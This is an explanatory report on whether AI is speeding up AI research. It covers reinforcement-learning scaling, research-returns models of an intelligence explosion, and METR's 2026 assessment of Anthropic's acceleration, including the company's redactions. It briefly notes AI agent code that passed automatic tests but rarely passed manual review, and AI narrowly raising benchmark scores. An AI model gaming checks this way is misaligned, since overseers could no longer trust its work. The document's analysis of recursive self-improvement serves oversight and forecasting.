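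Ord thinks the gains also took a lot of compute for their size. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published charts to estimate that matching the benefit of 100 times more compute at the time of use takes 10,000 times more compute in reinforcement learning. Companies could make such large increases only because they started with so little compute in reinforcement learning. Most further gains from this method would then have to come from models that reason for longer, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model.

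He expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". In the forum thread, he said that compute for reinforcement learning could probably increase tenfold about once more before it matched the first stage of training, and that companies could afford another tenfold increase after that. He also said that METR's horizons might keep rising partly because models were using more compute on each task. He doesn't expect progress to stop, but thinks that scaling up compute may become about half as important as it was. New methods could also replace it as a source of progress, as they did for hard disks.

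*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by an Epoch AI researcher, agrees that reinforcement learning works largely by letting models use longer reasoning, but disputes how much this will slow progress. The cost of reaching a given capability level falls by very roughly 5–10x a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (pieces of text) in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. Ord's 10,000x figure also comes from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers, and companies have probably made reinforcement learning more efficient since then. In one study, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as fast with added compute as an older one.

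The second objection matters more for doubling times. Falling prices determine how soon people can afford an ability that already exists, but METR's trend follows the newest models, which are tested before they become cheap. If better algorithms have doubled the slope of reinforcement learning, matching the effect of 100 times more compute at the time of use would take 100 times more reinforcement learning compute instead of 10,000 times more. Reinforcement learning would still lose the advantage of starting from a low base, but each increase in compute after that would have a much larger effect.

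Results so far don't favour the low-base argument, but they don't refute it. If Epoch AI's 2025 projection was right, the cheap increases in reinforcement learning compute should have been nearly over by mid-2026. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was still close to the trend for reasoning models that summer, and Claude Fable 5.2 was well above it in November. Outsiders can't tell how much compute went into reinforcement learning for these models, so the cheap phase may have lasted longer than expected. If OpenAI's perplexity figures are right, renewed progress in pretraining may also have made up for fading gains from reinforcement learning.

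## Chip and algorithm research: how diminishing returns lengthen doubling times

Whitfill and colleagues assumed that each improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder to find. If so, companies must keep increasing their research to hold doubling times constant, and doubling times lengthen if research stays fixed. Computer chips are the best-documented example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century (Moore's law), while chip makers greatly increased their research.

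### Why Moore's law held steady

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated research productivity for chips by dividing the growth rate of transistor counts, a steady 35% a year with continuous compounding, by the number of people researching chips. If this ratio had stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could have kept transistor counts growing exponentially.

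"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of chip researchers from research spending. It adds up the spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the average earnings of college-educated men to get the number of skilled people the money could have paid. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while chip density kept growing at the same rate. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year.

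Bloom and colleagues model diminishing returns by assuming that research productivity is proportional to A^(−b), where A is the transistor count. For chips, b is about 0.2 (7% divided by 35%). With constant effort, each doubling would then take about 15% longer than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). If companies had kept research at its 1971 level, the doubling time would have risen from two years to about eight by 2014, and transistor counts would have grown about 1,000-fold instead of about 3 million-fold.

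These figures depend on which spending is counted. If each firm's spending is counted only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, research productivity fell 8-fold. If only Intel and AMD are counted, it fell 352-fold, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so growth in its spending overstates growth in the industry's. Had research effort stayed constant, the doubling time in 2014 would have been about six years under the 8-fold estimate and about fourteen under the 352-fold estimate.

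Bloom and colleagues also assumed a constant growth rate for chips, so their data can't show whether growth would have responded to a different amount of research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a related problem in data for the whole US economy. Research effort and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that 67 yearly observations are worth only about three for separating the effect of extra researchers from that of diminishing returns. They couldn't rule out, at the usual 5% level, that extra researchers had no effect. It is hard to believe they had none in chips, where each generation took new manufacturing methods, but the exact value of b is doubtful.

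### How effort and efficiency combine

Kremer and Whitfill and colleagues used the same research equation with different letters. With A for efficiency and L for research effort, it is

dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × L^m.

For AI algorithms, A rises as the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match its pretraining performance by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. As before, the exponent b describes how fast ideas get harder to find, and m describes how much research gains from extra effort. The exponent m is usually below 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

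Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × L^m / A^b. As in Kremer's version, growth slows if effort is constant and is exponential if effort grows at a constant rate. In the exponential case, which is how Moore's law continued, A grows m/b times as fast as effort. If effort rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^(m−b), so growth accelerates if m is larger than b and slows if m is smaller.

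AI could bring about the last case by doing the research itself. An algorithm that halves the compute AI researchers need would let the same chips run twice as many of them. The returns to research, r = m/b, then determine whether doubling times lengthen or shorten. An r of 1.2 means that doubling all the research done so far produces 1.2 doublings of efficiency. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency adds enough AI researchers to make the next one faster.

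The table uses an m of 0.6 and assumes that the first doubling takes four months.

| b | r | Each doubling | Time for 7 doublings | Time for 14 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | about 7% shorter | 23 months | 37 months |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | the same | 28 months | 56 months |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | about 7% longer | 35 months | 91 months |

A small error in b is therefore enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. The strength of the effect depends on the difference m − b, not on r alone. With an m of 0.3 and a b of 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last. Unfortunately, when research effort and efficiency both grow exponentially, the data reveal r but not m and b separately. (In Ord's paper, r stands for the exponent 1 + m − b, which also has its threshold at 1.)

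For chips, b is 0.2 and Bloom and colleagues assume an m of 1, so r is 5. Progress can therefore accelerate strongly even though it needs 18 times as much research, provided that the research effort grows with the technology. Solomonoff's toy model, in which AI systems run on the chips they improve, had no diminishing returns and reached infinity after four years. With a b of 0.2, it would get there after 4.7 years. The main obstacles to such a loop are capital, which Moore's law has needed more and more of, and the time it takes to manufacture a new generation of chips.

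In the research equation, full automation starts an intelligence explosion only if r is above 1. If r is below 1, automation speeds up progress at first, but the speedup fades. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965, without this condition, that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion.

### Estimates of r for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for several kinds of software. For four of them, they had little more than an average doubling time for efficiency and a count of the authors who had published on the subject. They began with a range of possible values for r from 0.03 to 37, with a median of 1, and narrowed it using that one observation.

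| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (logic problems) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The speed of progress is a poor guide to r. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than computer vision, but with far less growth in the number of researchers.

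The data were much better for the chess program Stockfish, with 255 measurements of efficiency and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Simple division of the growth rate of efficiency (55% a year) by that of testing (23%) gives an r of 2.4. *Estimating Idea Production* uses a full statistical model and gets 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple division is valid only once the two growth rates have settled into a steady relationship, and Stockfish's progress was uneven, with a big jump in 2020 when it adopted a neural network. Simple division also gave a higher r than the full model for the other four kinds of software, though usually by less.

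None of these programs is a language model. A simple division for today's AI companies shows how much the estimate of r depends on the inputs. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improve by 3x to 6x a year. The table assumes that a company's research staff grows 1.6x a year and its computing power 4x, roughly OpenAI's recent pace. It gives the r that would apply if AI labour grew while the number of chips stayed fixed.

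| Labour's share of research input | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Two-thirds | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Half | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If labour's share is two-thirds, about the figure Whitfill and colleagues used for OpenAI, total research input grows about 2.2x a year. At the slower pace of algorithmic improvement, each doubling of this input produces 1.4 doublings of efficiency. Multiplying 1.4 by labour's share gives an r of about 0.9, while the faster pace puts r above 1. The true values are probably somewhat lower, because the simple method tends to overestimate r.

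Erdil and colleagues warn about the same problem in their estimates. If growing compute for experiments contributed to progress in computer vision, measuring research input by counting authors attributes to researchers some gains that came from compute. An r of 1.44 would fall to 0.96 if labour counted for two-thirds and compute had grown only as fast as the number of authors, and it would fall further if compute had grown faster.

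Forethought has published the best-known case for a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration driven by better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 study shares the view of Erdil and colleagues that software progress would slow down without a further feedback loop. Both sides therefore accept diminishing returns but disagree about whether AI researchers could overcome them without more chips.

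### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

The previous table assumes that ten times as much labour always multiplies research input by the same factor, even if chips are scarce. Labour and compute could be complements instead, so that extra researchers contribute less and less unless experiments grow too. Economists often describe this with the formula

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R is total research input, L is labour and E is compute for experiments. The number ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Below 1, R has a ceiling that no amount of labour can exceed.

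In the table, L and E both start at 1, and E stays there. The last column shows how many times the number of AI researchers can double before r falls below 1. It assumes that doubling both inputs would double efficiency three times, so that labour alone starts with an r of 1.5.

| Elasticity of substitution | R with 10 times the labour | R with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling on R | Doublings before acceleration ends |
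|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none | no limit |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 | 1 |

All three rows start with the same returns to labour, so an estimate of r above 1 today would be weak evidence about how long acceleration could last. Cunningham and colleagues similarly note that self-sustaining acceleration at one time doesn't imply that it will continue, because the strength of the feedback can fall.

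The dispute is largely about whether useful experiments need fewer chips as algorithms improve. If researchers can test an idea on half as many chips after efficiency doubles, the number of experiments rises with A and the ceiling keeps rising, which makes a software explosion more likely. But some ideas work on small models and fail on large ones. If researchers have to test ideas in runs close to the size of the largest models, and companies use efficiency gains to make those models more capable rather than to train them on fewer chips, a fixed stock of chips allows no more experiments than before.

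It is hard to tell from past progress how much algorithmic research depends on compute, because AI companies expanded their staff and their compute at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has depended on growing compute, but companies with growing compute had little reason to find out how much of it they needed. A shortage of high-quality training data could become another bottleneck.

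The basic model may also be too pessimistic because, as Ord points out, it counts only the number of AI researchers that the chips can run and treats their intelligence as fixed. AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and they would presumably do so whenever that helped more than adding researchers.

### What happens when generations stop getting shorter

Even with an r well above 1, acceleration requires the feedback loop to get faster. Ord argues that a minimum generation time rules out a singularity. His argument implies that if each generation of AI improves on the last by a constant factor, growth is superexponential while generations get shorter and exponential once they reach the minimum length. If each generation adds only a constant amount, growth becomes linear at that point.

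Suppose each generation doubles efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum generation time, efficiency becomes infinite after 60 months. If each generation must take at least one month, the acceleration ends after about 50 months, and efficiency doubles 27 times by month 60. With a three-month minimum, the acceleration ends after about 31 months, and efficiency doubles 16 times by month 60. If every generation took six months, efficiency would double 10 times by month 60.

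Ord expects exponential growth while humans do the research, then a period in which automation shortens the generations, then a faster exponential that eventually flattens. On this account, the superexponential part is a transition between two exponentials, much like a trend break that takes years to complete. If automation made AI research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, a year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

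The minimum would differ between feedback loops. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, and the slow loops would then determine the pace of progress.

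He also warns against inferring a singularity from a few rising growth rates. If capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, growth would be superexponential, but capability would never become infinite. An r above 1 over some range is only limited evidence for an explosion, because what happens outside that range matters just as much.

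### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues call growth in AI capabilities self-sustaining if it would keep accelerating without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They add up the effects of a better algorithm on the next improvement. A better algorithm uses up some easy ideas, but it also makes AI systems more capable, which helps them find further improvements. If AI labour rises in proportion to efficiency, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is the same as r being above 1.

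One estimate of how strongly AI speeds up its own development uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure capability. By this estimate, acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents came into use. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that would raise research productivity about 3.3-fold each year, compared with the roughly sevenfold gain needed for self-sustaining acceleration.

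They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but has been getting stronger and could soon cross the threshold. They describe the calculation as rough. The 9% is based on engineers' reports, which may differ from what a company such as Anthropic measures, and the estimate of the threshold is subject to all the uncertainty about diminishing returns. The shortfall is therefore better evidence about the current strength of the feedback than about when it might cross the threshold.

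Doubling times can also shrink while r is below 1. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, with m = 0.6 and b = 0.7, and that algorithmic efficiency currently improves 3x a year. If the number of chips grows 1.5x a year, the doubling time falls over several years from 7.6 months towards 3.4 months, because the new chips add researchers faster than ideas get harder to find. The doubling time then stays there as long as the supply of chips keeps growing at that rate. If the supply stops growing, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the one before.

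Acceleration is a poor test of whether AI self-improvement sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold with a reproduction number, like the one for epidemics, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger effects in later generations. An AI company could pass this threshold before anyone noticed faster progress, and it could also make rapid progress for other reasons without ever passing it.

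Several developments could raise r above 1. AI systems might learn to choose promising research directions, removing the bottleneck of human judgement. Researchers might find ways to test ideas on small models that carry over reliably to large ones. A new kind of algorithm could also make ideas easier to find for a while. A field can have increasing returns early on. In Bloom and colleagues' data on cancer, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before falling steeply. Language model research is young enough that it could also have increasing returns, though they could end quickly, as they did in cancer research.

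Other developments would lower r. Further improvements might require ever larger experiments, or data that AI systems can't produce. AI could also become very good at a narrow kind of work, such as raising scores on research benchmarks, without getting better at finding new kinds of algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such narrow gains from acceleration in broad capabilities, which would speed up work outside AI companies. With only narrow gains, time horizons on coding tasks could accelerate without most other work speeding up.

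AI companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing figures they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the company, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI systems produce. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

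## Anthropic in 2025 and 2026: whether AI assistance is already speeding up AI research

In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR see much of the internal data that Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance was probably the main cause. If so, the feedback loop between AI and AI research has already begun to speed up progress at one company. Earlier evidence was much weaker, and the first careful trial had suggested the opposite.

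### Developers who avoid working without AI

In a randomised trial, METR (2025) gave software developers real tasks and let them use AI tools on only some of them. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it made them faster. METR described this as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. When an AI agent worked alone on a few of the same tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review.

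METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it considered the data unreliable, as METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Those who did take part held some tasks back. One told METR that they avoided submitting work that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

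This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has five tasks that AI shortens from 20 hours each to two, and five that take four hours each with or without it. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 30, but if the developer submits only the second kind, the trial will show no speed-up. METR thinks its new data understate the benefit of AI for this reason. The trials therefore give no usable estimate of the speed-up from 2026 tools, but they show that developers can be wrong about whether AI is saving them time.

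### Anthropic's estimates before November

Anthropic's first published figures came from asking its staff. The LessWrong user wunan quoted a thread giving a median self-reported uplift of 2x among heavy users, and a mean above 3x, from a system card (the document of test results that accompanies a new model). A reply cited METR's 2025 trial as a reason not to believe these figures.

Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In its review, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument did not consider that AI might substantially speed up research long before it could do all of it.

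In April, Anthropic looked instead at its models' scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls the AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores of models before a chosen date and another to the scores of later models. The second line was 1.86 to 4.28 times as steep as the first, depending on the date. The range is wide partly because a late date leaves few models for the second line, so one strong model can determine its slope. Mythos's score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

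Anthropic then reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculated that this implies coding agents alone gave Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2x. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, eight times the code would mean eight times the research. The gain is smaller if extra code can partly replace other work. For example, if research output is a weighted product of coding and other work, with half the weight on coding, eight times the code raises output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8x.

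The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025. That is a strong assumption, because AI agents can easily produce long code. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report that described AI's effect on its research as significant but less than a twofold speed-up. METR could also read a private version, which was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version's central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was literally true, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a factor well below two.

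METR thought the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

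The published estimates then rose within weeks. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5x, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7x, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Some outsiders had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who had predicted 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

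### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR's assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of progress in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about fifteen interviews. It did not try the unreleased models itself, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

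In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

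The main public evidence is the AECI, on which Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

The earlier period includes most of the speed-up that Epoch AI found in public data and linked to reasoning models. If METR is right, Anthropic's pace has risen again, from a rate already faster than in 2023.

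### Why released models show less

METR got 1.9x instead of the 1.7x in the Haiku card because it added new, unreleased Anthropic models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Anthropic finished training three of them in July, August–September and September–October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR dated such models by the day most Anthropic employees could first use them.

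thezvi concedes that someone looking only at the released models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That interpretation is harder to defend given the newer internal models, which continued to improve at the faster pace.

A growing delay between internal use and release would also hide an acceleration. Suppose a company improves its models at 1.9 times the old rate, but the delay between staff getting a model and its release grows from one month to four over a year. Models released that year then cover only nine months of internal progress, so the pace looks like 1.4 times the old rate. This is the reverse of the mistake in AI 2027's footnote, where shrinking delays made progress look faster than it was.

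Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored well above the public trend on Epoch AI's index. One would expect such a score if the company's internal models were already ahead. It doesn't confirm the factor of 1.9, because a single strong model could also reflect another jump.

### How firm the factor of 1.9 is

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa notes that it doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x, which would leave almost no speedup to explain, to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fit about equally well.

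The jump around Mythos accounts for only part of the measured gain. According to Todd, Anthropic's internal index showed about six months of progress in two months during that jump, or four extra months. If progress had otherwise continued at the old rate, the year would have brought 16 months of progress, a factor of 1.3. The measured factor of 1.9 means almost 23 months, so about seven of the eleven extra months must have come from outside the jump.

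An unusually slow baseline may explain some of Anthropic's apparent 1.9x acceleration. METR suspects that Anthropic's growth in 2023–2025 was low for reasons that no longer apply. One could be the lack of reasoning models. Anthropic's first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, so Anthropic had none on the market for 11 of the 19 baseline months. If Anthropic had followed Epoch AI's field-wide rates of 6 points a year without reasoning and 14 with it, its baseline would average about 9.4 points a year, and staying on the reasoning trend afterwards would look like a 1.5x acceleration. If the one-off jump of about 5 points that came with reasoning is also counted in the baseline, the apparent acceleration falls to 1.1x. Anthropic's actual figures may differ, but this effect alone could account for a good part of the 1.9x.

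When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4x instead of 1.9x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The first would explain the whole gap only if Anthropic's measured rate before October 2025 was about a quarter below its true rate.

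METR also gives reasons it might be underestimating the pace. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, automating more research tasks could speed up progress again, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest scores could be wrong in either direction.

If Anthropic's pace had risen evenly from 1x in October 2025 to 2x a year later, it would have averaged 1.5x. To produce the 1.9x average, an even rise would have had to reach 2.8x by now, close to the upper end of METR's range. If the current pace is about 2x, most of the increase came early in the year and the pace has changed little since, which would be a trend break in late 2025 rather than continuing acceleration. The released evidence does not show which of these happened.

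### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That removes the simplest explanation and makes the result more surprising, because METR's staff had expected a marked acceleration to need a large increase in some other input, given diminishing returns and a dependence on compute.

AI labour is the obvious candidate explanation for the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9x, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI assistance would have raised the pace from about 1.2x to 1.9x. METR calls the 80% very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus about it. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement,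 and now they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

For now, AI seems to help mostly as an assistant. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described "signs of life" that it might soon be able to.

Staff report much larger gains. In informal emoji polls on Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express adds that this was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and a faster researcher can still spend a week waiting for a training run. In its May survey of AI users, METR (2026) warned that people have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions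 accurately, and it asked separately about speed and about the value of the work produced.

METR also looked for anything that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But it isn't confident in this finding, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding matters for extrapolation because most of the arguments for a slowdown in previous sections depend on one of these four.

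### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to say that it had relied on redacted material, and it acknowledged that the public must therefore trust its judgement much more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

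Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. In the same post, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

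Anthropic has a reasonable case for keeping its training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding summary numbers. For example, publishing a yearly growth rate for algorithmic efficiency would help outsiders estimate the returns to research without revealing how Anthropic achieved the gains.

METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis. Bot Mutiny lists two other matters that METR disclosed. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Neither matter seems likely to have raised or lowered the estimate of the pace.

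### From twice the progress to ten times the research labour

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks Anthropic has apparently crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. She calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress would require research labour to work roughly ten times as fast, and that compounding this gain would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual work, within about a year.

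A short calculation with the research equation gives a number similar to the factor of ten for a doubling. Suppose half of all progress on the index comes from growing training compute and half from better algorithms, the split AI 2027 used. METR found no acceleration in compute, so that half still contributes 0.5. For the total to double to 2, algorithms must contribute 1.5, so they must improve three times as fast as before.

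Tripling the speed of algorithmic progress takes more than three times as much labour, because of duplicated work and limited compute for experiments. If the speed rises with the square root of labour, the company needs nine times as much. In general, if P is the overall pace, s is the share of progress that comes from compute and x is the exponent on labour, the required increase in labour is

L = ((P − s)/(1 − s))^(1/x).

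The table shows L for a doubled pace. The exponent 0.67 corresponds to a labour share of two-thirds with no duplication of work, and 0.4 to the same share with m = 0.6, as in the previous section.

| Share of progress from compute | x = 0.67 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Half | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Two-thirds | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Cotra's factor of ten lies near the middle of this range. The required factor is more sensitive to the measured pace. With a compute share of one half and an exponent of 0.5, METR's lower figure of 1.3x would require 2.6 times the labour, the 1.4x that METR found across all developers would require 3.2 times, and 3x would require 25 times. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it would have to supply a factor of about seven.

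The Slack polls fit this calculation quite well. With the same values, twelve times the labour would give an overall pace of 2.2x. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the exponent is an assumption and the polls are rough.

### How the gain compounds

In this model, research labour rose tenfold while Anthropic made about two historical years of progress, where a historical year is a year's progress at the company's pace before October 2025. If this continues, every two historical years of progress will make research labour ten times as fast again. At an exponent of 0.5, each historical year then speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 10^(1/4), or 1.78.

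The table shows how many months after October 2026 the company would reach various amounts of further progress. The pace starts at about 2.1x, the model's result for ten times the labour. In the middle column, harder ideas cancel half of the labour gain (on a logarithmic scale), so each historical year speeds up algorithms by only 1.33x.

| Further progress | Pace stays the same | 1.33x faster per historical year | 1.78x faster per historical year |
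|---|---|---|---|
| 1 historical year | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 historical years | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 historical years | 23 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 historical years | 58 | 21 | 11.4 |
| Infinite | never | 23 | 11.5 |

In the right-hand column, compounding can give superintelligence within about a year. As with AI 2027's curve, the amount of progress superintelligence requires hardly affects the timing, because four historical years of progress take 10 months and ten years' worth takes little more than 11 months. The three columns look much the same for the first six months, so a forecaster watching the AECI in spring 2027 would still struggle to tell which was right.

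The most important assumption is that each further bit of progress adds as much research labour as the last. It could fail if AI has already taken over the coding and other easily delegated work, and the rest depends on human judgement. Diminishing returns can also weaken or stop the loop. If the growing difficulty of finding ideas cancelled the whole labour gain, the right-hand column would match the left-hand one, and Anthropic would continue at its new pace. In the previous section's terms, the question is whether the returns to research, r, are above 1.

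The calculation also assumes that AI caused the gain in labour. If hiring or a change of training method caused much of it, further AI progress won't automatically produce similar gains. And if most of the speed-up came in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part, the observed rise is a poor guide to how much AI progress speeds up research.

Finally, the model has no minimum generation time. In the right-hand column, Anthropic makes six historical years of progress in about five weeks near the end. The company's last three internal models finished training one or two months apart, so a single training run would have to deliver most of that progress. Ord's argument applies here almost exactly and suggests that progress would stop following the formula by about the tenth month. By then, Anthropic would still have made four historical years of progress in less than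 one year, much faster than anything seen so far.

Todd reached a similar date without this model. thezvi quotes him as extrapolating Anthropic's measure of how much of its research Claude "leads", and projecting that Claude will lead most of it by mid-2027 and nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic used its own models to rate that share, which it put at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. With only those two points, a straight line gives about 51% in February 2027, while an S-curve that approaches 100% gives at least 92%. The last tenth of research may also be harder to hand over than the first quarter.

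### Checkable tasks, other companies and real research

The AECI covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and progress on these may be faster than progress on messy work. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR names this as one way it could be overstating its findings. METR's November 2026 update supports the concern, since its staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful. Designing evaluations is fairly close to what AI researchers do, and it would have to speed up for AI to accelerate its own development.

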